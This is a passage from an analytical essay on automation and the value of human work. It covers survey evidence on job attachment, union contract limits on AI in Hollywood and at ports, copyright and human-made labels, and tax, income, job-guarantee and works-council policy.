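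Pelc also randomly varied the offer. People were more willing to halve their hours on full pay than to stop working completely. If work were only a burden, they should have preferred to stop. Many seem to want less work rather than none, which fits the British evidence that working one day a week is enough to get most of the mental health benefit.

People were also more willing to take the money from their former employer than from the government. Those on the political right were more resistant to buyouts, mostly because they disliked government programmes rather than because they were more attached to work. So in any such survey, some people refuse because of who is paying. Protestants, however, were more reluctant to stop working even when the money came from a lottery. Men and women resisted about equally, whereas in the Rohingya camps men seemed to gain more than women from having a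 job.

Protests can mislead people about how many others feel this way. When the Dutch government offered to buy out dairy farmers in 2022 to reduce nitrogen pollution, one protester said, "I don't want a bag of money from the government." But in an earlier poll, 40 percent of Dutch farmers had said they would give up their business for the right compensation.

### Satisfied, but ready to go

In Jacobs's survey, 81 percent of workers said they were satisfied with their jobs. This is hard to reconcile with Danaher's view that work is bad for most people. It also looks inconsistent with Gallup's finding that most employees aren't engaged, and with the finding that three quarters of workers would leave their jobs if they still received full pay.

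The figures are consistent if people judge their jobs against the alternatives they actually have. A warehouse worker who needs $40,000 a year may be satisfied with a job that pays it, has decent hours and is close to home, even if he isn't enthusiastic about the work and would quit if he got the money without it. Job satisfaction therefore mostly measures whether the job as a whole, including the pay, is acceptable. It is equally weak evidence that people would miss the work and that, as Danaher claims, they should hate it.

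Questions about meaning have a similar problem. *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026) reports a survey of US adults by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. Among workers, 70 percent called paid work extremely or very important to their sense of meaning and purpose, 64 percent said the same about their identity, and 81 percent, the highest figure, said it about their role in their family. Supporting a family takes money, so some of the meaning people find in work may come from earning, and a guaranteed income might replace only part of that. The refugees who worked felt more valuable to their families than those who received the same money without working.

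The survey's most quotable result is that 65 percent of adults agreed with a statement that people would be left without purpose and dignity if AI took meaning out of their work. But the statement already assumes that work will become less meaningful, which is closely related to losing purpose and dignity. It is also about people in general, so respondents could agree with it even if they were looking forward to retiring.

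Of the same adults, 62 percent expected most of the jobs that will be left to be dull and unfulfilling, and 68 percent expected most to pay too little for a decent life. Even so, 66 percent of workers were comfortable using AI at work or would welcome it with more training. These findings are compatible, because a person can find a tool useful and still worry about what employers will do with it.

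### People who expect to be replaced

Pelc found that workers in occupations threatened by automation or offshoring identified less with their jobs, even after he accounted for income, education and ideology. They were also more willing to take government money to leave. Miners were the most willing of all, despite the popular image of them as people who would never do any other work.

Jacobs found a similar pattern. People who thought AI was more likely to replace them wanted less money to leave their jobs. For each standard deviation of extra worry, that amount fell by about 2 percent of salary among people who mainly valued pay, about 3.5 percent among those who valued purpose, and 4 percent among those who valued other people's company.

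This is roughly what Gans's model predicts, since a worker who cares only about pay has no meaning to lose when a machine learns to do her job. But the survey can't confirm the model, because the result has other possible explanations. A threatened worker has reason to accept a lower offer because she may soon lose her job anyway. Jacobs points out that pessimists may both expect the worst from AI and accept less. Threatened jobs may also be worse jobs.

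If Gans is right, however, it is risky to take low attachment as a sign that people have little to lose. Suppose a survey in 2030 found that hardly any translators minded giving up translation. They might never have liked it much, or they might have loved it and already lost that attachment when machines made their work feel unnecessary.

### What a stated preference is worth

People also tend to defend what they are used to, and usually demand more to give something up than they would have paid to get it. Both Jacobs and Pelc asked people to give something up. Suppose an accountant earning $60,000 a year refuses $72,000 a year to leave her job. She seems to value the job at more than $12,000 a year beyond her pay. But if she had no job and already received $72,000 a year, she might not give up $12,000 of it and her free time to become an accountant. Neither survey asked both questions, though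 doing so would help to separate love of the work from fear of change.

She may also have ordinary financial reasons to refuse. A guaranteed income tied to her present salary would leave out future promotions. Jacobs tested this and found that it isn't the whole explanation, since people in their twenties, who have the most raises ahead of them, wanted the least money to leave. But he didn't ask people whether they trusted the guarantee, and someone who doubts that a government would keep paying for thirty years has good reason to keep her job.

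Habit can also hide a preference for change. A clerk who has typed up minutes for twenty years may say she wants to keep doing it because she can't imagine what else would fill the day. Once software takes over the task, she may be glad to stop, or she may find that typing the minutes was her only quiet hour. Shao and colleagues' interviews probably helped people think about these possibilities, but people can't report what a change is like before they have experienced it.

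Behaviour, where it exists, is better evidence than survey answers. Nearly all the refugees who said they wanted an extra week of work then did it. Most of the Swedish lottery winners kept their jobs, which might suggest that people exaggerate how readily they would leave. But most of the winners still needed a wage, whereas the offer in Jacobs's survey was permanent. No one has yet offered thousands of ordinary workers their full salary for life and counted how many quit.

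These doubts apply more to amounts, such as the 46.1 percent or the one in five, than to the order of people's preferences, because a biased scale can still rank things correctly. The more trustworthy findings are therefore that workers would rather hand over tasks that feel pointless than tasks they enjoy, and that people who care about purpose are harder to buy out than people who care about pay.

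### Workers and the people they serve

The workers in these surveys spoke for themselves, not for their customers. Shao and colleagues asked editors about editing, but publishers and authors pay for it. An author who wants a clean manuscript by Friday may not care that her editor enjoys the work. If an AI edits just as well for a tenth of the price, the editor's wish to keep the work is a reason for the editor to accept lower pay or edit as a hobby, but it gives the author little reason to pay the difference.

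Preferences can also conflict in the other direction, when workers are happy to give up a task but customers want a person to keep doing at least part of it. A therapist may be glad to let AI listen to her sessions and write up the notes, while her clients hate the idea of a machine in the room. Loan officers may want to stop handling applications that feel pointless to them. Most applicants just want a quick answer, but one who has been turned down may want to argue with a person.

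The public in Friis and Riley's survey was closer to the customers, but still a different group, since people without children rated childcare and atheists rated the clergy. Respondents learned that the AI would be cheaper, but they didn't have to pay to keep the human. Suppose a nursery with human staff costs $1,500 a month and one run mostly by machines costs $300. Some parents who sincerely called the second one repugnant would still use it because they couldn't afford the first.

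Their opinion would still deserve some weight, because a parent can think that children should have human carers and be unable to pay for one. Her purchase shows what she chose at those prices, and her survey answer shows what choice she would like to have. A nursery owner needs to know what she chose, but someone deciding whether to subsidise human nurseries would need to know both.

In an article on the survey, *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs*, which the Shanghai university SUFE reposted, Riley warns that businesses risk putting off both employees and customers if they let AI take over certain tasks, even where it does them better. He wants businesses to find out first where the public most values a personal touch.

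Art is the clearest case where the two sides seem to agree, because artists want to keep making it and the public wants artists to stay human. Yet the readers who thought ChatGPT had written their story rated it lower but paid as much as other readers to learn how it ended. If buyers behave like those readers, artists could lose sales even though the public sympathizes with them. Cashiers may have neither the public's sympathy nor its business, since the public is happy for machines to replace them. Shao and colleagues' survey covered computer tasks, so it couldn't show whether cashiers would miss chatting to regular customers.

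## Rules and policies that decide what is automated

Screen actors, unlike most cashiers, have a union strong enough to get limits on AI written into their contracts. Other workers depend on the rules that governments, employers or private bodies such as music services set for what machines do.

### Hollywood's writers and actors

American film and television writers went on strike for almost five months in 2023. The contract that ended the strike let studios keep using AI but removed some of their reasons for doing so. A studio can't have AI write a first draft and then pay a writer the lower rate for a rewrite, because AI text doesn't count as earlier source material. It also can't make writers use AI, and it has to tell them if any material it gives them was generated by AI. The law firm DLA Piper (2023) noted that the writers' union could challenge the use of existing scripts to train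 AI.

These terms mainly protect writers' pay, but the rule about first drafts also lets writers keep a part of the work that people in the experiments seemed to mind losing.

The Writers Guild of America's new contract runs until May 2030. According to the union's summary, it keeps all the 2023 protections and adds one about AI training. A company that licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system must tell the union in writing. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers, which is a much weaker right than a right to be paid. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the summary "fairly light" on AI. The union had other priorities, particularly its health fund, which it expects will gain at least $321 million.

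Actors went further. In 2023 they won the right to give consent and be paid when a studio makes a digital replica of them, according to RedShark News. Their 2026 contract also covers synthetic performers, which AI creates without copying a particular person. Screen Global Production's *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers* (2026) quotes the main clause, under which producers "do not intend" to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". Screen Daily reports that members approved the contract with 91.4 percent in favour.

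TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* explains that, under the clause, a producer who wants to use a synthetic performer has to notify the union, bargain with it, and show that the synthetic is better for the film than both an actor and an actor's digital replica. If they can't agree, the union can go to an arbitrator and seek more in damages than an actor would have earned. The contract doesn't define "significant additional value". The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, thinks this helps actors because the uncertainty "is itself a deterrent". He expects each case to take about a month, which a producer would have to build into the shooting schedule.

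People in the industry had expected the union to propose a simpler rule, which they called the "Tilly Tax" after an AI-generated actress named Tilly Norwood. A studio that used a synthetic performer would have paid a union fund whatever it would have paid an actor. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the idea was a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. But the tax had the advantage that a synthetic performer would have cost at least as much as an actor. A studio would therefore have had a reason to use one only if it made the film better, and nobody would have needed to argue about what "significant" means.

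The contract may harm viewers if it makes films more expensive or stops studios from making films they could have afforded with a synthetic cast. But viewers can watch something else, including films by people the contract doesn't bind, such as a teenager with an AI video generator. If audiences like those films just as much, studios will lose customers and actors will lose work anyway. Because viewers can switch, the contract can't harm them very much, but it also can't protect actors for long unless viewers care about watching people.

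### The docks

A shipping company has fewer alternatives to a port than a viewer has to a film, so limits on port automation could cost the public more. The contract for dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts covers 24,000 employees at 14 ports and raises their pay by 62 percent over six years, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*. The text, published by the employers' alliance USMX, sets these limits until the end of September 2030:

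- Employers can't build fully automated terminals or use fully automated equipment to handle containers. "Fully automated" means "devoid of human interaction".
- They can't use remotely operated cranes to move containers between ship and shore.
- They can't use automation or AI for clerical work.
- They can introduce most other new technology only after agreeing with the union on staffing, or after an arbitrator has decided.

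If the two sides disagree, talks and the arbitrator's decision are limited to about seven months in total, not counting the hearings. The union can ask for an independent audit of any technology that has gone through this process. A terminal that breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day into a local fund for workers, and if it refuses to admit the violation, the union can withhold labour.

The contract allows some cranes in the container yard to be operated remotely, as long as an operator controls the movement of the cargo and each machine has at least one operator while ships and trucks are both being served. The clerical rules are harder to defend. Truckers and other outsiders enter their appointments into one computer system, and a union clerk then has to enter or confirm the same information in another. Clerks must also watch every container pass through the gate live, rather than on a recording.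 Some of this checking may catch mistakes, but some looks like make-work.

Dockworkers have also accepted new technology in return for money. Containers eliminated much of the work of packing and unpacking cargo at the docks. Since 1960, carriers have paid a royalty of $1 a ton on containerised cargo that union members didn't pack or unpack, and they added a second dollar in 1977. Both royalties supplement dockworkers' wages. On the West Coast, a different union has allowed employers to automate since 2008. The Pacific Maritime Association, which represents the employers, says in its *Technology Automation Fact Sheet* (2025) that workers got substantial benefits in return, including a pay guarantee and training. These bargains protect workers' incomes, while the East Coast contract also protects their jobs.

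### Do the limits cost the public much?

*Yes, America Should Automate Dock Work* (2024), from ITIF, a think tank that favours technology, argues that dockworkers are asking for higher wages without higher productivity, and that consumers will pay for it. American Action Forum's *The U.S. Port Competition Problem* makes a similar case, pointing out that only eight US ports were among the world's 100 most efficient in 2023. The best, Charleston, ranked 53rd. But Charleston is covered by the East Coast contract, and FreightWaves reports that the previous contract had already banned equipment "devoid of human interaction", so limits on automation can't be the whole reason that American ports do badly.

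Evidence on automated ports is mixed, and much of it comes from groups with a stake in the answer. An employers' report described by APM Research Lab found that automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach processed containers twice as fast as conventional ones. *Port Automation Hurts Economy, Says Study Funded by Longshore Union*, in Transport Topics, describes a study that found production was typically lower at automated ports and that two automated terminals had cost dockworkers $41.8 million a year in wages. Those lost wages aren't all a loss to society, because the employers keep the money they no longer pay out.

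The US Government Accountability Office, which has no obvious stake in port automation, reported in *Port Infrastructure* (2024) that some terminal operators found automated equipment slower, while others said it stacked containers more densely. Operators and others in the industry agreed that automation can make the work safer. In a survey cited by APM Research Lab, automation cut operating costs by 15 to 35 percent but lowered productivity by 7 to 15 percent. The savings might make up for the lost productivity for a terminal's owner, but not for a shop waiting for its stock.

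The union wouldn't need a ban on automated cranes if employers never wanted to buy them, so employers presumably want to automate at some terminals. The ban is most expensive at those terminals, and it will become more expensive as the machines improve. The charge against the union is strongest for clerical work. Industry members told GAO that automating processes holds more promise than automating equipment, according to S&P Global. The contract forbids using AI for this kind of work. The limits therefore protect incumbents, probably at some cost to everyone else, but nobody has shown that the cost is large.

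### Copyright, prizes and labels

Copyright also gives companies a reason to employ people, because in the US only work by a human author qualifies. The Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone don't give a person enough control to be the author of what an AI produces, though people can claim what they add or rearrange. In 2023 it refused to register a prizewinning picture that Jason Allen had made with the image generator Midjourney, because he wouldn't give up his claim to the parts the AI had made. He said he had used at least 624 prompts. A Beijing court, however, recognised a man's copyright in an AI image that same year because he had chosen and adjusted the prompts.

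If an AI draws a cartoon rabbit for a studio without human help, American copyright law lets any toymaker copy it, whereas the studio can own the copyright for decades if an illustrator draws it. The rule therefore protects illustrators' income without banning anything. Its cost falls mainly on companies that automate, and the public can use the AI-drawn rabbit for free. But the rule also gives the studio a reason to claim falsely that an illustrator drew the rabbit. The Copyright Office relies on applicants to disclose AI-generated material, and although they can lose their registration for a false statement, often nobody outside the studio could prove that it was false.

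Other rules protect the premium on human work by showing buyers which works people made. In 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched a "Human Authored" mark for books. Authors sign a declaration that they wrote the text themselves, apart from minor help such as spell-checking, and the guild mostly takes their word for it. The Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, accepts music made partly with AI but requires a meaningful human contribution.

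Music services have to judge far more work than a prize jury does. In January 2026 Bandcamp, where musicians sell directly to listeners, banned music made wholly or largely by AI and asked users to report suspicious tracks. Deezer, a streaming service, uses software to detect AI-generated tracks, then labels them and leaves them out of its recommendations, but people can still play them. In late 2025 Deezer said about a third of the tracks it received each day were entirely AI-generated. It also reported a survey in which 97 percent of people couldn't tell such music from human music, so listeners may not catch many AI tracks to report.

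When nobody can check a label, honest sellers lose money to dishonest ones. Suppose buyers would pay $30 for a print by an artist and $24 for one by an AI. If half the prints labelled as human-made are really by AI, and buyers know this but can't tell which, a labelled print is worth about $27 to them. The artist then loses $3 on each print, which goes to the seller who mislabels an AI print. Detection software can reduce these losses, but it sometimes flags human work as AI-made, and a musician whose song is wrongly flagged may find it hard to prove that she wrote it.

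Checking how someone works is easier than inspecting what they made. A concert audience can watch the pianist, and a publisher can ask for early drafts or question the author, much as Etingof and Gerovitch want universities to do with mathematicians. These checks take time, so they suit a prize with ten finalists better than a service that receives tens of thousands of songs a day.

### Taxes and research

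Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo argued in 2020 that the US tax system encourages too much automation. They estimated that the effective tax rate was more than 25 percent on labour but only about 5 percent on software and equipment after the 2017 tax cuts.

Taxes can also cause the so-so technology problem. Suppose a worker would do a job for $40,000 after tax, and taxes bring the cost of employing him to $54,000. A machine that does the same work costs $45,000, or about $47,000 with tax. The firm buys the machine and saves $7,000. But society has spent $45,000 to spare him work he would have done for $40,000, so it is $5,000 worse off, and the government has lost about $12,000 in revenue. Without the taxes, the firm would have kept him.

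Acemoglu and colleagues calculated that ideal tax rates would raise employment by about 4 percent. If Congress couldn't agree on those rates, they suggested a tax on automating tasks that people still do relatively well. That tax would be hard to administer, because the same AI model can help one accountant and replace another, and the tax office would have to distinguish the two cases. Taxing wages and equipment at more equal rates avoids this problem. However, lowering taxes on wages and raising them on equipment would benefit workers at the expense of people who own capital, and could also discourage investment in worthwhile machines, including medical ones.

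Taxing labour and machines equally would correct the price of labour, but it would not account for whether people like the work. Firms could still automate a job people love whenever a machine was cheaper.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) want governments to influence which machines get built by directing research toward tools that make people's expertise more valuable. A tool that helps a nurse interpret a difficult test makes her skills more useful, while a system that tests and treats patients without her makes her skills less useful. Governments could favour the first kind when funding research, and a public health service could favour it when deciding what to buy. Taxpayers would pay for this, and patients would get worse care if the tool worked less well than the system it displaced.

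Subsidizing AI tools that help workers such as nurses could protect both achievement and being needed, but only if the nurse still adds something to the work. If the Mechanize founders are right that full automation will outcompete such tools, the subsidies would have to keep growing. AI that explains things to a nurse may also need only small changes to do the job alone, so officials would have trouble funding AI that helps nurses without speeding up the development of AI that replaces them.

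In a July 2026 economics paper, Dynan and Elmendorf consider what the government should do if AI brings some mixture of faster growth, more inequality, lost jobs and a larger share of income for owners of capital. They conclude that policies which work across many of these futures would be especially valuable. Equal taxation meets that standard fairly well, since it makes sense even if AI displaces few people.

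### A guaranteed job or a guaranteed income

If many people lose their jobs anyway, a government can guarantee them an income, a job or both. A guaranteed job could also make them feel needed, if there is useful work to do.

Paying $1,000 a month to each of roughly 270 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, before any savings on other benefits. Ten million guaranteed jobs at $45,000 each, including supervision and equipment, would cost $450 billion. Each job would cost almost four times as much as one adult's yearly payments, but only people who wanted a job would take one. Taxes would fund either program, though AI companies or owners of capital could pay most of them.

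In 2020, Austria began a trial job guarantee in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that contains Marienthal, offering paid work to every long-term unemployed resident. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that participants had more money, more structure in their days and a stronger sense of belonging, though their physical health didn't change. Only about 60 people took part. Because their income rose when they worked, this trial, unlike the one in the Rohingya camps, can't separate the effect of working from the effect of having more money.

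*People Want Jobs, Not UBI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports a survey of just over 1,000 people in 60 countries. Asked to choose between two worlds, 52 percent preferred one with guaranteed jobs and 39 percent preferred one with guaranteed income. The survey also found that 40 percent expected AI to automate their job within ten years, but only 21 percent thought it should. With an average of about 17 people per country, the survey can't show how opinion differs between countries.

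Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* describes a much larger American poll with similar results. Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 people to imagine that machines did almost all paid work. Most groups preferred a jobs guarantee, including Trump voters, swing voters and people who hadn't voted, while consistent Democrats leaned more toward a basic income. Young people and non-voters were the most positive about being free to pursue their interests, but fewer than 30 percent of them thought it would be a good thing.

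Cash payments are more popular when AI companies fund them. In June 2026, Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* found that the most popular of several proposals, supported by 39.9 percent of 1,000 people surveyed, was to tax AI companies and data centres and share the money among all Americans. Free retraining got 37.3 percent, banning AI 17.7 percent and doing nothing 8.7 percent. Respondents could apparently choose more than one answer. The preference for jobs may therefore partly reflect doubts about who will pay for an income and whether it will last.

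### Seventy-nine policies

The Center for Shared AI Prosperity (CSAIP) ran the most extensive poll on these choices, asking 56,000 Americans about 79 economic policies. Respondents read very short arguments for and against a policy, then chose to support or oppose it, with no undecided option. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) reports that 61 of the policies had more supporters than opponents, and a dozen led by at least 40 percentage points. Policies on training and the labour market were clearly more popular than those on taxation, income support or ownership of AI.

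The poll's wording may have raised support, since its one-sentence arguments gave little information about what a policy would cost a particular household, and undecided people had to take a side. CSAIP's founders include the pollster David Shor and a veteran of the Obama and Biden administrations, according to *Announcing the Center for Shared AI Prosperity*, and most of the ideas it tested were progressive. CSAIP acknowledges that a popular policy may not be effective.

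People seem to like familiar policies more than policies about AI. Of the 48 policies that mentioned AI, 31 had majority support. If CSAIP counted support the same way throughout, 30 of the 31 policies that didn't mention AI must have had majority support. A politician who wants to help displaced workers might therefore do better to present a policy as job training than as a response to AI.

Other polls find strong support for helping workers adjust. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans think it very or extremely important for the government to protect the country's workers as AI develops. In another poll, covered by Fortune (2026), workers supported notice of layoffs, free training at community colleges, and wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a worse-paid job. These measures help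 people move from one job to another, which is useful only while there are other jobs, but they don't prevent any activity from being automated.

*Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) surveyed 24,493 people in 11 countries, mostly European. Demand for strict rules on workplace AI was highest when jobs disappeared without any extra profit for firms, and it fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. Like economists, the public therefore seems to most dislike "so-so technology", which replaces workers but does little to raise productivity.

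### Shorter hours

A government could also share out the remaining work by shortening the working week. Economic Security Project's *Five places to start on the AI transition* suggests making a four-day week normal as AI raises productivity. This would give people more free time and let them keep their colleagues and their place at work. The British evidence on short working weeks suggests that they would lose little from the change.

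Under a four-day week, workers lose income if their weekly pay falls. If it stays the same, employers bear the cost unless people get as much done in four days. When German unions won shorter hours in the 1980s and 1990s, hourly wages rose to compensate. The economist Jennifer Hunt found that firms didn't hire more people as a result and may have hired fewer. Shorter hours may therefore be a good way to share the gains from automation but a poor way to create jobs.

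Workers usually like a four-day week. A 2025 study by Fan, Schor and colleagues followed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations that tried one without cutting pay, and found less burnout and more job satisfaction after six months. The organisations had volunteered, so they were probably the ones where the change was easiest to make. A hospital that needs someone on the ward every day would have to hire more nurses or buy more machines.

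### A say inside the firm

Most of these policies treat a job as a single thing, but workers often want to give up one task and keep another. They could negotiate this with their employer if they had some power over the decision. German law entitles them to limited power through works councils. Employees can elect one at any workplace with at least five permanent staff, though fewer than half of private-sector employees have one.

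The employer has to inform the council about plans to use AI and discuss their effect on the work. The employer also needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, which includes much office software. If a larger employer plans a major change that will eliminate jobs, the council can demand compensation for the workers, but it can't forbid the change.

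The strongest of these rights therefore concerns surveillance, and the works council can't veto automation just because a task is meaningful to the staff. In 2024 a labour court in Hamburg ruled that a company could let its staff use ChatGPT without the works council's agreement, because the staff used private accounts that the company couldn't see. If an employer wanted to automate the most enjoyable part of a job with software that recorded nothing about the staff, it would have to consult the council but wouldn't need its consent.

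Even so, works councils seem to affect which work firms automate. Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2019) compared German workplaces using a 2016 survey. Workplaces with councils generally used less digital technology, but where many employees did physically demanding work, councils were associated with greater use. This pattern is consistent with workers handing over the physically demanding work and keeping the rest. But workplaces with councils differ from others in many ways, and the survey predates today's AI.

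Requiring consent protects the value people find in doing tasks themselves better than a ban does, because it lets them give up the tasks they dislike. It also delays automation and reduces the employer's savings, and the employer may pass some of that cost on to customers, who have no seat on the council. A council can't do much about the harm in Gans's model, where a machine makes work feel less needed before any firm has bought it.

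American workers mostly lack such a right. In *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (2026), the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez notes that union membership is at a historic low just as AI threatens to disrupt work. He proposes letting unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, which would bring them into contact with workers everywhere. This might eventually give more workers a say over technology, though they would first meet the union after losing their jobs.

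### Can the state stay neutral?

Some liberals object to any policy whose purpose is to keep work meaningful. People disagree about what makes a life good, and a government that taxes everybody to preserve satisfying jobs favours those who want satisfaction from their work over those who would rather have money or free time. The philosopher Richard Arneson argued along these lines in 1987. If the state makes sure people have a fair share of income and opportunity, they can decide for themselves how much pay to give up for a more interesting job, as the bookkeeper does.

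Others reply that leaving the choice to markets also favours a way of life. Markets respond to what people will pay for, so they serve someone who wants cheap scans much better than someone who wants a career reading them. Markets also work within rules that governments make. If a government taxes employers heavily for hiring people and lightly for buying software, it has already influenced what gets automated, even if it leaves the decision to the market. The philosopher Beate Roessler argued in 2012 that work shapes people's ability to live autonomously, so a liberal state should care what jobs are like even if it takes no view on the good life.

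The two sides partly mean different things by neutrality. No policy, including inaction, affects every way of life equally, so no state can be neutral in its effects. Liberals usually ask instead that the state have neutral reasons for its policies. On that view, a government may not keep doctors writing letters because it thinks letter-writing is good for them, but it may stop taxing labour more than machines, make sellers tell the truth about who painted a picture, or compensate people for harm that others do to them. Neutral reasons could therefore justify much of what defenders of human work want.

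Public opinion doesn't settle the rest. In Fathom's *AI Governance*, 66 percent of Americans preferred ensuring that work keeps its meaning and economic security, while 23 percent preferred letting market forces decide. But the question combined meaning with security, and many people may have cared only about security. Neutrality is also meant to protect the minority who disagree, so a large majority doesn't justify abandoning it.

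A government can sometimes let people choose between human and automated service. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans would favor policies to limit job and wage losses* reports that 62 percent of Americans in a 2017 survey favoured letting customers pay extra to deal with a person instead of a machine. Customers who don't care who serves them wouldn't have to pay for a person, and those who do care would bear the cost, though poorer customers may not be able to afford it.

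This is harder when an activity depends on a whole profession. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in the 1980s that a liberal state could subsidise art without judging that art lovers live better lives, because a rich culture gives later generations more to choose from. The same reasoning could justify paying some mathematicians to train and work without AI so that later generations could still take up the subject, even if few taxpayers ever read a proof. But it could also justify saving almost any dying craft, and a government that can't afford to save them all would have to decide which are worth passing on.
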